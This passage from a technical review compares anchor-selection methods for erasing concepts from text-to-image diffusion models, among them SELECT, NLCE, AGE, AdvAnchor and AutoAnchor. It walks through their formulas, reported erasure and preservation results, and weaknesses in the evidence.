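A ratio of 1 means the candidate evokes the word as strongly as the erased concept does. The program ranks the candidates by ratio and keeps only those with the lowest ratios.

For the erased concept "car", the average probability was 0.005. "Train" scored 0.0013, or 0.27 times the average. The ratio was 0.34 for "bus", 0.56 for "bicycle", 0.89 for "motorcycle" and 1.34 for "truck". This step therefore favours "train" and would probably drop "truck".

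A fluency score then ranks the survivors. It uses perplexity (PPL), which measures how surprising a language model finds a piece of text. If $p$ is a prompt containing the erased concept and $p'$ is the same prompt with the anchor in its place, the score is

$$\text{fluency} = \frac{PPL(p)}{PPL(p')}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "a corgi asleep on a sofa" has a perplexity of 60. A substitute that raises it to 80 scores 0.75, and one that keeps it at 60 scores 1. The candidate with the highest score becomes the anchor. This step selects for plausibility, on the assumption that a word that fits the sentence will also fit the picture.

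For the corgi, SELECT chose the dachshund as the anchor. It used the remaining siblings (the poodle, beagle, basset hound, chihuahua and pug) as retained concepts to protect them, because the edit was most likely to damage them. The table lists some of the other choices.

| Erased concept | Anchor | Protected neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog | raccoon, lion, tiger, bear, wolf |
| Dog | cat | wolf, raccoon, lion, tiger, zebra |
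| Garbage truck | excavator | front loader, grader, ambulance, taxi, fire truck |
| Banana | avocado | apple, orange, grape, pineapple, strawberry |
| Watermelon | pumpkin | cantaloupe, honeydew melon, cucumber, pineapple, squash |
| Spider-Man | Batman | Iron Man, Superman, Wonder Woman, The Flash, Aquaman |

These choices are sensible, and a person might have made most of them. But the cat is not a fair test of the procedure, because the instructions to DeepSeek include a worked example with "cat" as the input and "dog", "raccoon" and "wolf" as the answer.

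### How reliable are the scores?

The activation ratio is reliable only if BERT has learned reasonably well which words are related to each concept. It seems to have done so for everyday objects. When Zhang and colleagues surrounded the word "car" with related words, BERT was 5.4 times as likely to produce it as in a neutral sentence, and for "knife" the factor was about 64. For "corgi" it was 0.16, so the related words made it less likely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such specific concepts depend less on context and re-emerge less easily. But the result could also mean that BERT has learned little about corgis, which would leave the filter with little information for ranking alternatives to "corgi".

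The ratios for "blood" also look odd. Of five candidates, only "sap" had a ratio below 1, at 0.67. The others were "red liquid" at 1.14, "water" at 1.30, "paint" at 1.77 and "juice" at 2.42. Taken literally, the last ratio means that "juice" evokes the context of blood more than twice as strongly as "blood" does. The related words were probably not specific enough to blood, so the ratio may partly measure how common a candidate's associations are.

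The evidence that a low ratio prevents re-emergence comes mainly from pictures of cars and blood, in which the erased concept came back less often when the anchor had a lower ratio. A chart in the revised paper covers more concepts and shows that those with stronger contextual associations generally re-emerge more. However, the chart compares different erased concepts, whereas the filter has to compare anchors for the same concept.

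The fluency score probably favours common words, since frequent phrases have low perplexity whatever they describe. That would help explain why "dog" beat "raccoon" as the anchor for "cat". The bias may be harmless, because the image model should also draw common things well, but being common is not the same as being close to the erased concept. In Zhang and colleagues' example pictures from erasing the corgi and the cat, the more fluent anchors gave better images and kept more of the original scene.

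### The object results

The revised paper tests SELECT on nine objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the closed-form editor SPEED. All three versions use the same SPEED settings, and CLIP classifies the images. The figures are averages.

| Anchor | Erased object still recognised | Neighbours recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| "General" | 35.6% | 91.6% |
| SELECT's choice | 0.5% | 92.5% |

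SELECT's advantage is almost entirely in removing the erased object. The model still drew that object in more than a third of the pictures with either fixed anchor, but hardly ever with SELECT's anchor. Results for neighbouring concepts were about one percentage point better with SELECT.

The first version of the paper used ten objects and reported weaker results for SELECT. CLIP recognised the erased object in 3.6% of SELECT's images, compared with 32.5% for the empty prompt and 27.1% for the general anchor. It recognised synonyms of the erased object in 25.6% of SELECT's images, about half the rate for the fixed anchors. It recognised neighbours in 95.5% of images with SELECT, compared with 91.9% for the empty prompt and 88.4% for the general anchor.

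Much of the difference between the two versions comes from the choice of objects. The revised list drops the bird, the Eiffel Tower, Pikachu and the lesser panda, and adds the motorcycle, the watermelon and Spider-Man. SELECT had erased the four dropped objects least well, leaving 21.7% of birds, 5.0% of Eiffel Towers and 3.3% of each of the other two recognisable. The six objects that stayed averaged about 0.5% in the first version, which is also the average for the revised list.

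SELECT failed most clearly on "bird". It left a fifth of the birds in place and reduced recognition of neighbouring concepts from 95.7% to 82.9%, while both fixed anchors kept it above 96%. "Bird" covers robins, ducks and owls, so a single sibling may be a poor substitute for all of them. For Pikachu, the general anchor removed slightly more than SELECT did, although SELECT did better on synonyms.

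SELECT did very well on "dog", although that concept is also broad. The general anchor removed dogs almost completely (0.8% remained) but reduced recognition of their neighbours from 99.5% to 44.4%. SELECT's anchor, "cat", removed dogs completely and left the neighbours at 99.4%. This is the best evidence in either version that an anchor choice can avoid severe damage, though it comes from a single concept.

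### How much of the gain comes from the anchor?

The "general" baseline in the revised experiment used the word "ground" as the anchor for every object. "Ground" is not a superclass of "corgi" or "banana", so the experiment doesn't show whether SELECT beats "dog" or "fruit", the anchors that most developers would try first.

The SELECT and fixed-anchor versions also protected different concepts. For the corgi, SELECT protected five other dog breeds, while the fixed-anchor versions protected Pikachu, a banana, a bicycle, a statue and an umbrella. SPEED only makes changes that leave the protected concepts alone, so SELECT's edit could not do much harm to a poodle whichever anchor it used. The shared settings also turn off a filter in SPEED, probably the one that normally decides which concepts most need protection. If so, the fixed-anchor versions protected neighbouring concepts less than SPEED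 usually would.

The advantage in removal is harder to attribute to the protected list. Protecting dog breeds prevents changes in directions that corgis share with other dogs, which should make a corgi harder to remove, if it has any effect. The anchor is therefore the more likely cause. One possible mechanism is the leak that Lu and colleagues found when they built MACE, in which the other words and markers in a prompt still carry the erased concept after an edit to its name. An empty anchor puts nothing in the corgi's place, so these traces may be enough to bring it back. "Ground" doesn't exclude the corgi either, because a picture can easily show a corgi on the ground. "Dachshund" does conflict with the corgi, since both words describe the main subject. The five-type experiment gives this explanation only mixed support. Sibling and unrelated anchors suppressed the erased concept more than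 generic or empty ones did, but visually similar anchors, the type that included the dachshund, suppressed it less.

Testing a version of SELECT that changes only the anchor, without the protected siblings, would show how much the anchor alone helps preserve other concepts. The appendix to the revised paper includes such a version, but only shows its pictures beside those from the full method and gives no accuracy figures. The first version of the paper has similar pictures for erasing "banana". The model drew apples, coconuts, mangoes and pineapples poorly without the protected siblings and better with them, so the list of protected concepts appears to account for a good part of the preservation.

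The five-type experiment varied only the anchor, but most of the anchors it tested were not the ones SELECT chose. Three objects appear in both experiments, and only one of SELECT's anchors for them, the excavator, was on the sibling list. Zhang and colleagues also kept the protected list constant when they erased celebrities and artists, but those edits removed 100 concepts at once.

None of these results separates the effect of the two scores from the effect of the language model's list. The baselines had no such list, so SELECT's lead over them could come entirely from asking DeepSeek for sibling concepts. A developer who took the first reasonable name on the list might do just as well.

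### A rule in place of a score

*Differential Vector Erasure* chooses anchors by a fixed rule instead of scoring them. The rule is to use a broader category or, failing that, a similar but clearly distinct concept. In a fully automated variant, a language model proposes the anchor, and the paper reports results comparable to those with hand-picked anchors.

For the twelve ImageNet objects in its main test, the anchors included "dog" for the English springer, "building" for the church, "ball" for the golf ball, "fruit" for the banana and "cat" for the Siamese cat. The parachute's anchor was "cloth", its material rather than a category that contains it, so even a simple rule leaves some room for judgement.

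The method works on FLUX.1-dev, a newer model that learns to predict a velocity, the direction in which each step should move the noisy image. It leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the velocity while the image forms. At every step the model makes one prediction for the user's prompt, one for the anchor and one for the erased concept. The difference between the last two gives a direction from the erased concept towards the anchor:

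$$\Delta v = v(c_a) - v(c_e)$$

The program then measures how far the user's velocity points along this direction:

$$q = \frac{v_{\text{user}}\cdot\Delta v}{\lVert\Delta v\rVert}$$

A strongly negative $q$ means the picture is heading towards the erased concept. The program adds a correction of length $\kappa(\tau - q)$ in the direction of $\Delta v$ only when $q$ is below a threshold $\tau$. The settings were $\tau=-15$ and $\kappa=3$ for every kind of concept.

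Suppose a prompt for an English springer gives $q=-30$. The correction has length $3\times(-15+30)=45$, which moves $q$ to $+15$. This is past the neutral point, so the picture now moves away from the springer. A prompt for an apple might give $q=-10$, which is above the threshold, so the picture doesn't change.

A superclass anchor should therefore cause less trouble here than in ordinary redirection, where some of the dogs drawn for "English springer" would still be springers. This method uses only the difference between the model's predictions for "English springer" and "dog". The subtraction cancels much of what springers have in common with other dogs, and the correction pushes away from what remains.

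The results agree with this reasoning. With 20 images per concept, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 3.3% of pictures and the other objects in 86.3%, close to the unedited model's 88.3%. For Concept Ablation, adapted to FLUX, the figures were 4.2% and 81.6%. With ESD's negative guidance, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 26.3% of pictures. Bui and colleagues' superclass anchors left between 9% and 19% of the erased objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but this is only a loose comparison because the models, classifiers and number of guesses differ.

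The English springer is the only dog among the tested objects, as in the object tests of UCE and ESD, so the figure for retained objects does not measure how well other breeds are retained.

The threshold also limits the effect on unrelated prompts, much as a good anchor does in other methods. In a test on nudity with $\kappa=2$ and $\tau=0$, the detector found 155 exposed body parts and the CLIP score on ordinary captions was 30.18. Without the threshold check, the count fell to 22 but the CLIP score dropped to 24.83, because the correction then applied to every prompt. The two extra predictions at each step triple the time for one image, from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. Because the weights stay the same, anyone with a copy of the model can leave the correction out.

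### Mixing neighbours back in

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026) presents NLCE, a method that removes the erased concept's directions from the model's text representation at generation time. It replaces them with a weighted mix of the concept's neighbours instead of a single anchor.

To find the neighbours, the program compares the erased concept's text embedding with those of a large pool of names, such as Wikipedia article titles, and keeps the most similar. It uses a model that predicts how concrete a word is to discard abstract terms, and Wikipedia page views to discard obscure ones. Then it generates ten images for each remaining candidate and ranks the candidates by the CLIP similarity between their images and images of the erased concept. Unlike SELECT, this search uses the image model to be edited, so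 it can detect when that model generates similar images for two concepts.

The mix comes from two projections. A projection keeps the part of a vector that lies along certain directions and drops the rest, like a shadow on a wall. Let $P_F$ project onto the directions of the erased concept and $P_N$ onto those of its neighbours, with more weight on the more important directions. The method then multiplies the key and value matrices by

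$$P = I - \beta P_F + \gamma P_N P_F$$

The term with $\beta$ removes the part of a vector that belongs to the erased concept. The term with $\gamma$ projects that part onto the neighbours and adds the result back.

For example, suppose $\beta=\gamma=1$, the erased concept is at $(1,0)$, and there is one neighbour at $(0.8,0.6)$. Removal turns the erased concept into $(0,0)$, and adding the neighbour term gives $(0.64,0.48)$, which points in the same direction as the neighbour. The mix therefore works as an anchor without anyone having named one. Removal alone would turn the neighbour into $(0,0.6)$, a rotation of 53 degrees, while the added term makes it $(0.51,0.98)$, a rotation of about 26 degrees.

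Two further steps find the parts of the image where attention to the erased concept persists, reduce that attention, and set the features there to zero.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 94 dog breeds and 34 kinds of flower, a much harder test of neighbouring concepts than ten unrelated objects. The table shows the results for two breeds, with 25 images per breed. The RECE method repeats closed-form edits to catch embeddings that would still bring the concept back.

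| Method | Chesapeake Bay retriever still recognised | Other breeds recognised | Bluetick still recognised | Other breeds recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 49.1% | 0% | 56.7% |
| MACE | 0% | 42.6% | 0% | 45.6% |
| RECE | 0% | 61.5% | 0% | 73.3% |
| NLCE | 16% | 79.1% | 0% | 75.9% |

After erasing one breed, UCE and MACE each lost about half of the others. NLCE kept the most, though when it erased the retriever, the breed still appeared in four of the 25 images. For the bluetick, NLCE led RECE by less than three points. The methods differ in much more than their replacement concepts, so the table can't isolate the effect of the neighbour mix.

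Tests of the neighbour weight $\gamma$ had mixed results. With ten dog breeds erased, weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 all gave 91.9% accuracy on the other breeds. With celebrities, accuracy on the people to keep was 89.6% at a weight of 0.8, about 94.5% at 0.9 and 1.0, and 85.6% at 1.2. Shi and colleagues tried a weight of zero, which removes the mix, only when erasing nudity. Under otherwise identical settings, the detector found 81 exposed body parts without the mix, 67 at a weight of 0.5 and 73 at 1.0. Testing a zero weight on the dogs and flowers would have been most useful, since the mix should matter most there.

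The automatic search also makes mistakes. For the alpine sea holly, a spiky blue flower, the neighbours included Flor de la Mar, a Portuguese ship, and Mount Sunflower, a hill in Kansas. For the bluetick, they included Huckleberry Hound, a cartoon dog. Both erasures still worked, so either the method can tolerate a few wrong names or the mix has less influence than its place in the formula suggests.

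The edit failed when the whole list was wrong. For the dog breed "Chow", the search returned names that look or sound similar, including a restaurant chain (Chi-Chi's), a former president of Singapore (Wee Kim Wee) and the chief executive of TikTok (Shou Zi Chew). The model went on drawing chows, and this one failure raised the average for the ten-breed test. When Shi and colleagues searched for "Chow (Dog Breed)" instead, the list contained ten kinds of dog, including the Pomeranian, the Welsh corgi and the rough collie. Reading the original list would have revealed the problem before the edit.

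## Can the anchor be found by optimisation?

SELECT compares words without using the image model. An optimiser can instead adjust the anchor numerically while measuring how the image model responds, and the result may be a point in embedding space that matches no word. After comparing seven kinds of anchor, Bui and colleagues built such a search into Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). Zhao and colleagues used their own findings about close anchors to develop AdvAnchor. *AutoAnchor* (Wen, Zeng and Ding, 2026) averages the embeddings of several replacement words and then optimises the result. *AEGIS* (Li et al., 2026) optimises a point that represents the whole erased concept and pushes the model away from it.

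These methods are easy to confuse because the word "adversarial" appears throughout this literature with different meanings.

| Method | What the search adjusts | Sense in which it is adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| AGE | Weights on the words in a list | The search looks for the anchor on which the current edit does worst, while training improves the edit |
| AdvAnchor | The erased concept's own embedding | A small change to the input produces a large change in the original model's output |
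| AutoAnchor | An average of several words' embeddings | None |
| AEGIS | A point that stands for the erased concept | Training prepares the model for attackers who search for prompts that bring the concept back |

A method can also train against attackers without optimising its anchor. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) first uses adversarial training to find the edited model's weaknesses, then erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning, with an anchor concept in the objective to limit the damage.

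### Searching a word list for the hardest anchor

AGE fine-tunes the model and searches for the anchor at the same time. Its objective, averaged over the concepts to erase, is

$$\min_{\theta'}\;\max_{c_a}\;\Big[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_a)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_a)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_a)\rVert^2\Big]$$

The minimisation is ordinary erasure, with the anchor as the one retained concept. The maximisation picks the anchor for which this combined loss is currently largest.

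Bui and colleagues give a reason for each term. A synonym produces almost the same prediction as the erased concept, so its first term is close to zero and maximising the objective rules it out. The second term measures how much the edit has disturbed the anchor. Damage falls mostly on concepts near the erased one, so a large second term should indicate a closely related concept.

This reasoning describes only part of training. The table uses the worked example from the closed-form edit, with the erased concept at $(1,0)$, to show how the scores change. It gives the sum of the two terms for three candidates, with $\lambda=1$, before any edit and after an edit has fully redirected the erased concept to the anchor at right angles to it.

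| Candidate | Position | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.04 | 3.52 |
| Near | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| At right angles | (0, 1) | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Before the edit, the two models are identical, so the second term is zero for every candidate and the first term favours the most distant one. After the edit, the order reverses. The first term is now large for synonyms because the edited model's response to the erased concept has moved far from the original model's response to a synonym. The second term is also large because the edit changed the model's response to the synonym as well. The erased concept itself would score highest, at 4.

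Real training changes the anchor and the model a little at a time, so it need not go to either extreme. But the objective doesn't reliably keep the search away from synonyms or very distant concepts, so the list of candidate words also has to limit the search. For each erased concept, AGE keeps only the 100 words whose CLIP text embeddings are closest to its own.

Testing all 100 words at every step would still be slow, so the program gives each word a score and blends their embeddings. Gumbel-Softmax, a standard way of making a nearly discrete choice adjustable by gradients, turns the scores into weights:

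$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big((s_i+g_i)/\gamma\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((s_j+g_j)/\gamma\big)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, $g_i$ is random noise and $\gamma$ is the temperature. The anchor's embedding is the weighted sum of the words' embeddings. Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, the program can calculate which scores to raise. A low temperature concentrates the weight on a few words. Without the noise, two words with scores of 1.0 and 0.8 get weights of 55% and 45% at a temperature of 1, but 88% and 12% at 0.1, the temperature that AGE uses.

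All scores start equal. At each of 1,000 training steps, the program picks one of the erased concepts, adjusts that concept's word scores once to increase the loss, and then adjusts the model's weights once to reduce it.

Mixing two concepts' embeddings in gradually changing proportions doesn't always change the image gradually. When Bui and colleagues moved step by step from "English springer" to "church", "French horn" or "garbage truck", the pictures changed smoothly. Between "English springer" and "Border collie", the dog changed abruptly when the collie's share rose from 40% to 50%. They list this as a limitation of the mixture.

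### How well AGE erases and preserves

The main test uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Imagenette, the set of ten ImageNet classes that ESD and UCE also used. Each edit erases five classes at once and leaves the other five alone. The results are averages over four edits, with 500 images per class. A class counts as recognised if it is among the classifier's top five guesses.

| Method | Erased classes still recognised | Retained classes recognised |
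|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 11.1% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 49.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 3.2% | 66.5% |
| MACE | 2.4% | 72.8% |
| AP | 3.9% | 79.9% |
| AGE | 4.3% | 95.6% |

Four of the other methods erased slightly more than AGE, but the differences are small compared with the variation between edits. AGE's lead in preservation is large, and it also holds for top-1 accuracy, which was 73.6% for AGE, 55.2% for AP and 78.0% for the unedited model. On everyday captions, AGE and AP had almost the same FID (16.1 and 16.3).

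Some of AGE's lead may come from the test itself. AGE protects its anchor during training, and for objects it draws anchors from the 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include the retained classes. When a retained class was among the 100 candidates, AGE could select it as the anchor and protect it.

The word list matters a lot. Bui and colleagues also ran the same search on four lists, each cut to 100 candidates.

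| Source of candidate words | Erased classes still recognised | Retained classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 categories | 6.5% | 94.4% |
| 3,000 common English words | 12.3% | 85.4% |
| CLIP's 49,408 word fragments | 15.0% | 87.6% |
| ChatGPT's list of similar objects | 58.2% | 96.5% |

ChatGPT's list erased poorly because its candidates were too close to the erased concepts. For "church", the search selected "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". "Chapel" had already qualified as a synonym in the group's test, where the classifier's top five predictions included "church" for every picture of a chapel. According to the argument for the first term, the maximisation should have rejected it.

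With the ImageNet list, the anchors started close to the erased concept and drifted towards less related ones as training went on. This fits the first term, because the loss for an anchor shrinks as the edited model learns to imitate it, which favours switching to another. The published tests don't include an edit that picks anchors at random from the same list of 100, so they don't measure how much the search adds to a well-chosen list.

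For nudity, the search passed through anchors such as "Model", "Drawing" and "Toy". When the group compared these anchors with the body parts that a nudity detector looks for, all three were strongly related to feet and less so to breasts and genitals. This explains why the edited model exposed fewer sensitive body parts than models edited with the other methods in the comparison, but still drew bare feet. Because the objective also preserves the anchor, whatever an anchor shares with the erased concept tends to survive.

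The nudity edit scored an FID of 14.20, better than AP at 15.52 and UCE at 15.98. All three scores are lower than the unedited model's 16.1. Since an edit is unlikely to have improved the model's general ability to generate images, small FID gaps here are weak evidence of better preservation.

AGE did not clearly lead on the styles of five artists. For the erased style, where a lower CLIP score against the prompt is better, AGE's pictures scored 22.44 and AP's scored 21.57. For the retained styles, where higher is better, AGE scored 30.45 and AP 30.13. MACE kept the retained styles best, at 31.52, but erased least, at 27.96.

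AGE's weakness is incomplete erasure. When Bui and colleagues prompted the edited Imagenette models with synonyms of the erased classes, the classifier still recognised the erased class in 37.7% of AGE's pictures, compared with 15.3% of MACE's. AGE did better on synonyms of the retained classes, where the classifier recognised the class in 90.0% of its pictures, compared with 73.3% of MACE's. Searching for an anchor close to the erased concept may leave the model more able to generate that concept from synonyms.

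The same trade-off appears when more concepts are erased. When all 25 NetFive classes were erased together, AGE with ImageNet words left 34.4% of the erased classes recognisable, and ESD left 21.7%. But AGE kept 91.8% of 75 other classes, while ESD kept 72.1% and UCE almost none. AGE's advantage over ESD was largest for classes close to the erased ones. Among instruments such as the cello and the guitar, 80.4% of pictures remained recognisable with AGE and 33.4% with ESD. With the list of common English words, AGE erased more (19.8% remained) but kept only 73.9% of the other classes, barely more than ESD.

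Results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 also favour AGE. It kept 83.4% of the retained Imagenette classes and ESD kept 75.5%, but this comparison is less certain because AGE's figure varied by almost ten points between edits.

### Perturbing the erased concept's own embedding

AdvAnchor creates an anchor without a word list by adding a perturbation $v$ to the erased concept's embedding $e$, so the anchor is $e+v$. In a longer prompt, it changes only the part of the embedding that belongs to the erased concept, so the anchor otherwise resembles the original prompt. This is in line with Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that anchors preserve other concepts best when they are close to the erased concept but lack its defining features.

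To find $v$, the program gives the original model a noisy image and compares its predictions with and without the perturbation. There are two ways of comparing them. The whole-prediction variant lowers the cosine similarity between the two predictions:

$$\cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(e+v),\;\epsilon_\theta(e)\big)$$

The prompt-effect variant first subtracts the model's response to the empty prompt, which leaves only what each embedding contributes:

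$$\cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(e+v)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing),\;\epsilon_\theta(e)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big)$$

In both cases the optimisation stops when the similarity reaches zero, meaning the two vectors are at right angles, or after 30 steps. The program then trains the cross-attention layers for one step towards the current anchor and moves on to the next noisy image. A second term in the training loss, with a weight of 10, keeps the response to the empty prompt fixed.

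The objective has no term that limits the size of the perturbation, but the learning rate and the step limit restrict it indirectly. Each step moves a coordinate by roughly the learning rate of 0.0001, so with 30 steps per image and 50 images, no coordinate should move by much more than 0.15.

The stopping rule is far stricter for the whole-prediction variant. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model predicts $(10,0,0)$ for the empty prompt, $(10,1,0)$ for the erased concept and $(10,0,1)$ for some other concept. Most of each prediction is noise that the model predicts whatever the prompt. The last two predictions have a similarity of 0.99, so the whole-prediction variant would continue. Subtracting the empty-prompt prediction leaves $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which have a similarity of zero, so the prompt-effect variant would stop.

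The nudity experiments are consistent with this. For the whole-prediction variant, raising the step limit from 20 to 50 cut the number of images with exposed body parts from about 205 to 95. The unedited model produced 815. For the prompt-effect variant, the number stayed between about 199 and 238 with no trend, because the search had usually stopped long before the limit.

This also means that if the whole-prediction variant reached its stopping point, its target would be a prediction unrelated to the noise in the image. A model trained on that target could no longer remove the noise, and its pictures for the erased prompt would probably break down. The step limit may stop the search before that point.

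Zhao and colleagues tested both variants on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased nine artists' styles and nine Imagenette objects, one at a time, and generated 250 images for each concept they evaluated. The last column gives the FID between the edited and original models' images for the erased style, so a higher number means a bigger change.

| Method | Erased style recognised | Other styles recognised | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised | FID for erased styles |
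|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.2% | 99.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0 |
| ESD | 2.8% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 81.0% | 310 |
| Concept Ablation | 20.9% | 94.2% | 16.8% | 82.5% | 241 |
| AdvAnchor, whole-prediction | 4.2% | 94.1% | 3.1% | 85.7% | 417 |
| AdvAnchor, prompt-effect | 10.2% | 95.8% | 18.3% | 82.9% | 280 |

Concept Ablation is the most informative comparison for AdvAnchor because the two use the same kind of training and differ mainly in the anchor. On styles, AdvAnchor's whole-prediction variant cut recognition of the erased style to about a fifth of Concept Ablation's level and preserved other styles equally well. The prompt-effect variant cut recognition to half of Concept Ablation's level and preserved other styles slightly better. On objects, only the whole-prediction variant erased better than Concept Ablation.

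ESD still removed styles a little more completely than either variant. However, Van Gogh's style accounts for almost all of the whole-prediction variant's remaining 4.2%. The classifier recognised that style in 34% of pictures after the edit, compared with 4% for one other style and none for the other seven.

The variant that erases best also produces the pictures furthest from the originals on the erased prompts, with an FID of 417. This counts as a success in the table, but FID rises whether the model produces a sensible picture in another style or a meaningless pattern. The retained styles also changed more, with an FID of 107 for the whole-prediction variant and 81 for Concept Ablation, even though the classifier recognised them equally often.

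An anchor that has no name is most useful for concepts with no obvious replacement. Zhao and colleagues tested AdvAnchor on six broad categories of harmful content, including hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. A classifier they trained still recognised the erased category in an average of 4.1% of AdvAnchor's pictures, compared with 53.8% for ESD and 63.5% for Concept Ablation. For violence, AdvAnchor's figure was zero. The classifier had seven unsafe categories and one safe category made up of ImageNet photographs, and it isn't clear how it would label a distorted picture.

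### Matching attention maps

AutoAnchor starts from a mixture of replacements and moves towards the erased concept, whereas AdvAnchor starts at the concept and moves away until the model's predictions differ. Wen and colleagues require the resulting anchor to be a related alternative to the erased concept but not a synonym, and to be "manifold-proximal", meaning that redirecting to it should keep the model's output among realistic images.

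The first stage finds words that are related to the erased concept but are not synonyms for it. A language model writes sentences that contain the concept, such as "He always dreamed of driving a Porsche down the Autobahn". The program masks the concept, has the language model predict the missing word, and keeps the most frequent predictions. For "Porsche", these included "car", "Ferrari", "BMW", "Audi", "truck" and "Porsche" itself. The program then groups the words by their embeddings, discards every word in the same group as the erased concept, and averages the embeddings of the rest.

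The second stage adjusts this average. It uses the cross-attention maps $A_l$, which record how strongly each patch of the image attends to each part of the prompt in layer $l$. With $e_e$ for the erased concept's embedding and $e_a$ for the anchor's, the program minimises

$$\sum_l \lVert A_l(x_t,e_e)-A_l(x_t,e_a)\rVert^2$$

averaged over denoising steps and noisy images of the erased concept. An anchor with similar maps should lead the model to put something of the same shape in the same place.

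This loss has a trivial minimum, since the erased concept's own embedding matches its maps exactly. AutoAnchor therefore adds a penalty that keeps the anchor's distance from the erased concept between two limits, which are the distances to the nearest and farthest word groups from the first stage. If the nearest group contains near-synonyms, the lower limit will be too small to exclude them, so the first requirement still depends on how well the first stage worked.

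### Does a badly placed anchor push images off course?

Wen and colleagues support their third requirement with a theorem. Realistic images fill only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible latents. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 that space has $d\approx16{,}384$ dimensions, while the surface may have $d^*$ between 100 and 1,000. They write the direction of an edit as

$$\Delta=\epsilon_\theta(c_e)-\epsilon_\theta(c_a)$$

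and split it into a part along the surface and a part $\Delta_N$ that points away from it. For a poorly chosen anchor, or for the empty prompt, the theorem states that

$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta_N\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}>1-\frac{d^*}{d}-\delta\right)\;\ge\;1-e^{-d\delta^2/8}$$

for any margin $\delta$ from 0 up to 1. With $d^*=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, at least 89% of the squared length of $\Delta$ points off the surface, with a probability above 99%. Wen and colleagues conclude that such edits inevitably damage the model.

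The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that $\Delta$ points in a nearly random direction. A random direction in 16,384 dimensions has only about 6% of its squared length in any fixed set of 1,000 dimensions, so the result follows immediately. The calculation would give the same answer for any random vector, even one unrelated to images. For good anchors, the paper drops the assumption and defines them as those whose $\Delta$ lies mostly along the surface. The paper therefore assumes the difference between good and bad anchors rather than deriving it.

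There are also good reasons to doubt that the direction is random. When the anchor is the empty prompt, $\Delta$ is the bracket in the guidance formula, which Stable Diffusion multiplies by about 7.5 at every step of ordinary image generation. If 89% of it pointed away from realistic images, guidance would probably ruin nearly every picture. Gandikota and colleagues also found recognisable styles when they decoded the same bracket into an image.

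Another difficulty is that a fully successful edit makes the model respond to the erased concept as it used to respond to the anchor. The original model draws realistic pictures for "angry cat", for "truck" and for no text, so fully redirecting the erased concept to any of them should also give realistic pictures. The theorem might still apply to the path the weights take during training, but Wen and colleagues don't measure how far any edit moves off the surface.

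Their appendix also conflicts with the assumption. In the proof of a related result, they split $\Delta$ for the empty prompt into the true difference between the two responses and the network's approximation error. They treat the true difference as lying entirely along the surface, which is consistent with a nearly random $\Delta$ only if $\Delta$ is almost entirely approximation error.

Wen and colleagues' guarantee for AutoAnchor also depends on the assumption that two prompts with similar attention maps can differ only slightly in the off-surface direction. They call this a strong assumption. It is reasonable to expect that matching the maps makes an edit gentler, but the evidence has to come from the experiments.

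### What AutoAnchor achieves in practice

AutoAnchor can run with its own training loss or supply the anchor for an existing method. The experiments measure removal with the CLIP score between the pictures and the erased concept, where lower is better. The strongest competitor was CCRT, which erases concepts one after another.

| Erased concept | ESD | CCRT | Concept Ablation | Concept Ablation with AutoAnchor's anchor | AutoAnchor alone |
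|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey Mouse | 27.22 | 26.04 | 28.54 | 26.12 | 18.77 |
| Van Gogh style | 24.94 | 19.33 | 30.85 | 25.02 | 19.02 |
| Nudity | 32.65 | 32.00 | 33.34 | 32.06 | 28.85 |

Wen and colleagues report that AutoAnchor improves concept removal by up to 31.04%, measured against ESD on Mickey Mouse. Against CCRT, the best earlier method for that concept, the improvement is 28%, and for Van Gogh it is under 2%, within the paper's 5% error margin.

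AutoAnchor's loss is close to Concept Ablation's, with an added term that preserves the model's predictions without a prompt. With the same kind of anchor, Concept Ablation scored 26.12 on Mickey Mouse, while AutoAnchor alone scored 18.77 (lower is better). The training settings must therefore explain much of the headline result. Changing only the anchor in Concept Ablation lowered the score by 8.5% for Mickey Mouse, 18.9% for Van Gogh and 3.8% for nudity, which is a better estimate of the anchor's contribution.

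Across seven existing methods, AutoAnchor's anchors lowered the score by an average of 6.3% for Mickey Mouse, 6.3% for Van Gogh and 3.6% for nudity. A single method can dominate these averages. For Mickey Mouse, CCRT's score fell by 28%, while the other six methods' scores fell by 2.7% on average, which is less than the error margin. CLIP scores for retained concepts rose by 6.7% when erasing Mickey Mouse, 5.3% for Van Gogh and 0.6% for nudity. The search added 4% to 8% to the training time of about 15 minutes per concept.

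One experiment tests whether the attention-map stage is necessary. According to the paper, using only the average of the replacement words as the anchor made the scores for Van Gogh 0.55% worse on average, while the optimised anchor improved them by 6.28%. The 0.55% figure is wrong because the table lists the rise in Forget-Me-Not's score, from 32.71 to 33.86, as 9.44% when it is 3.5%. With this corrected, the plain average improves removal by 0.3%, which is still close to nothing, so the attention-map stage appears to matter for Van Gogh.

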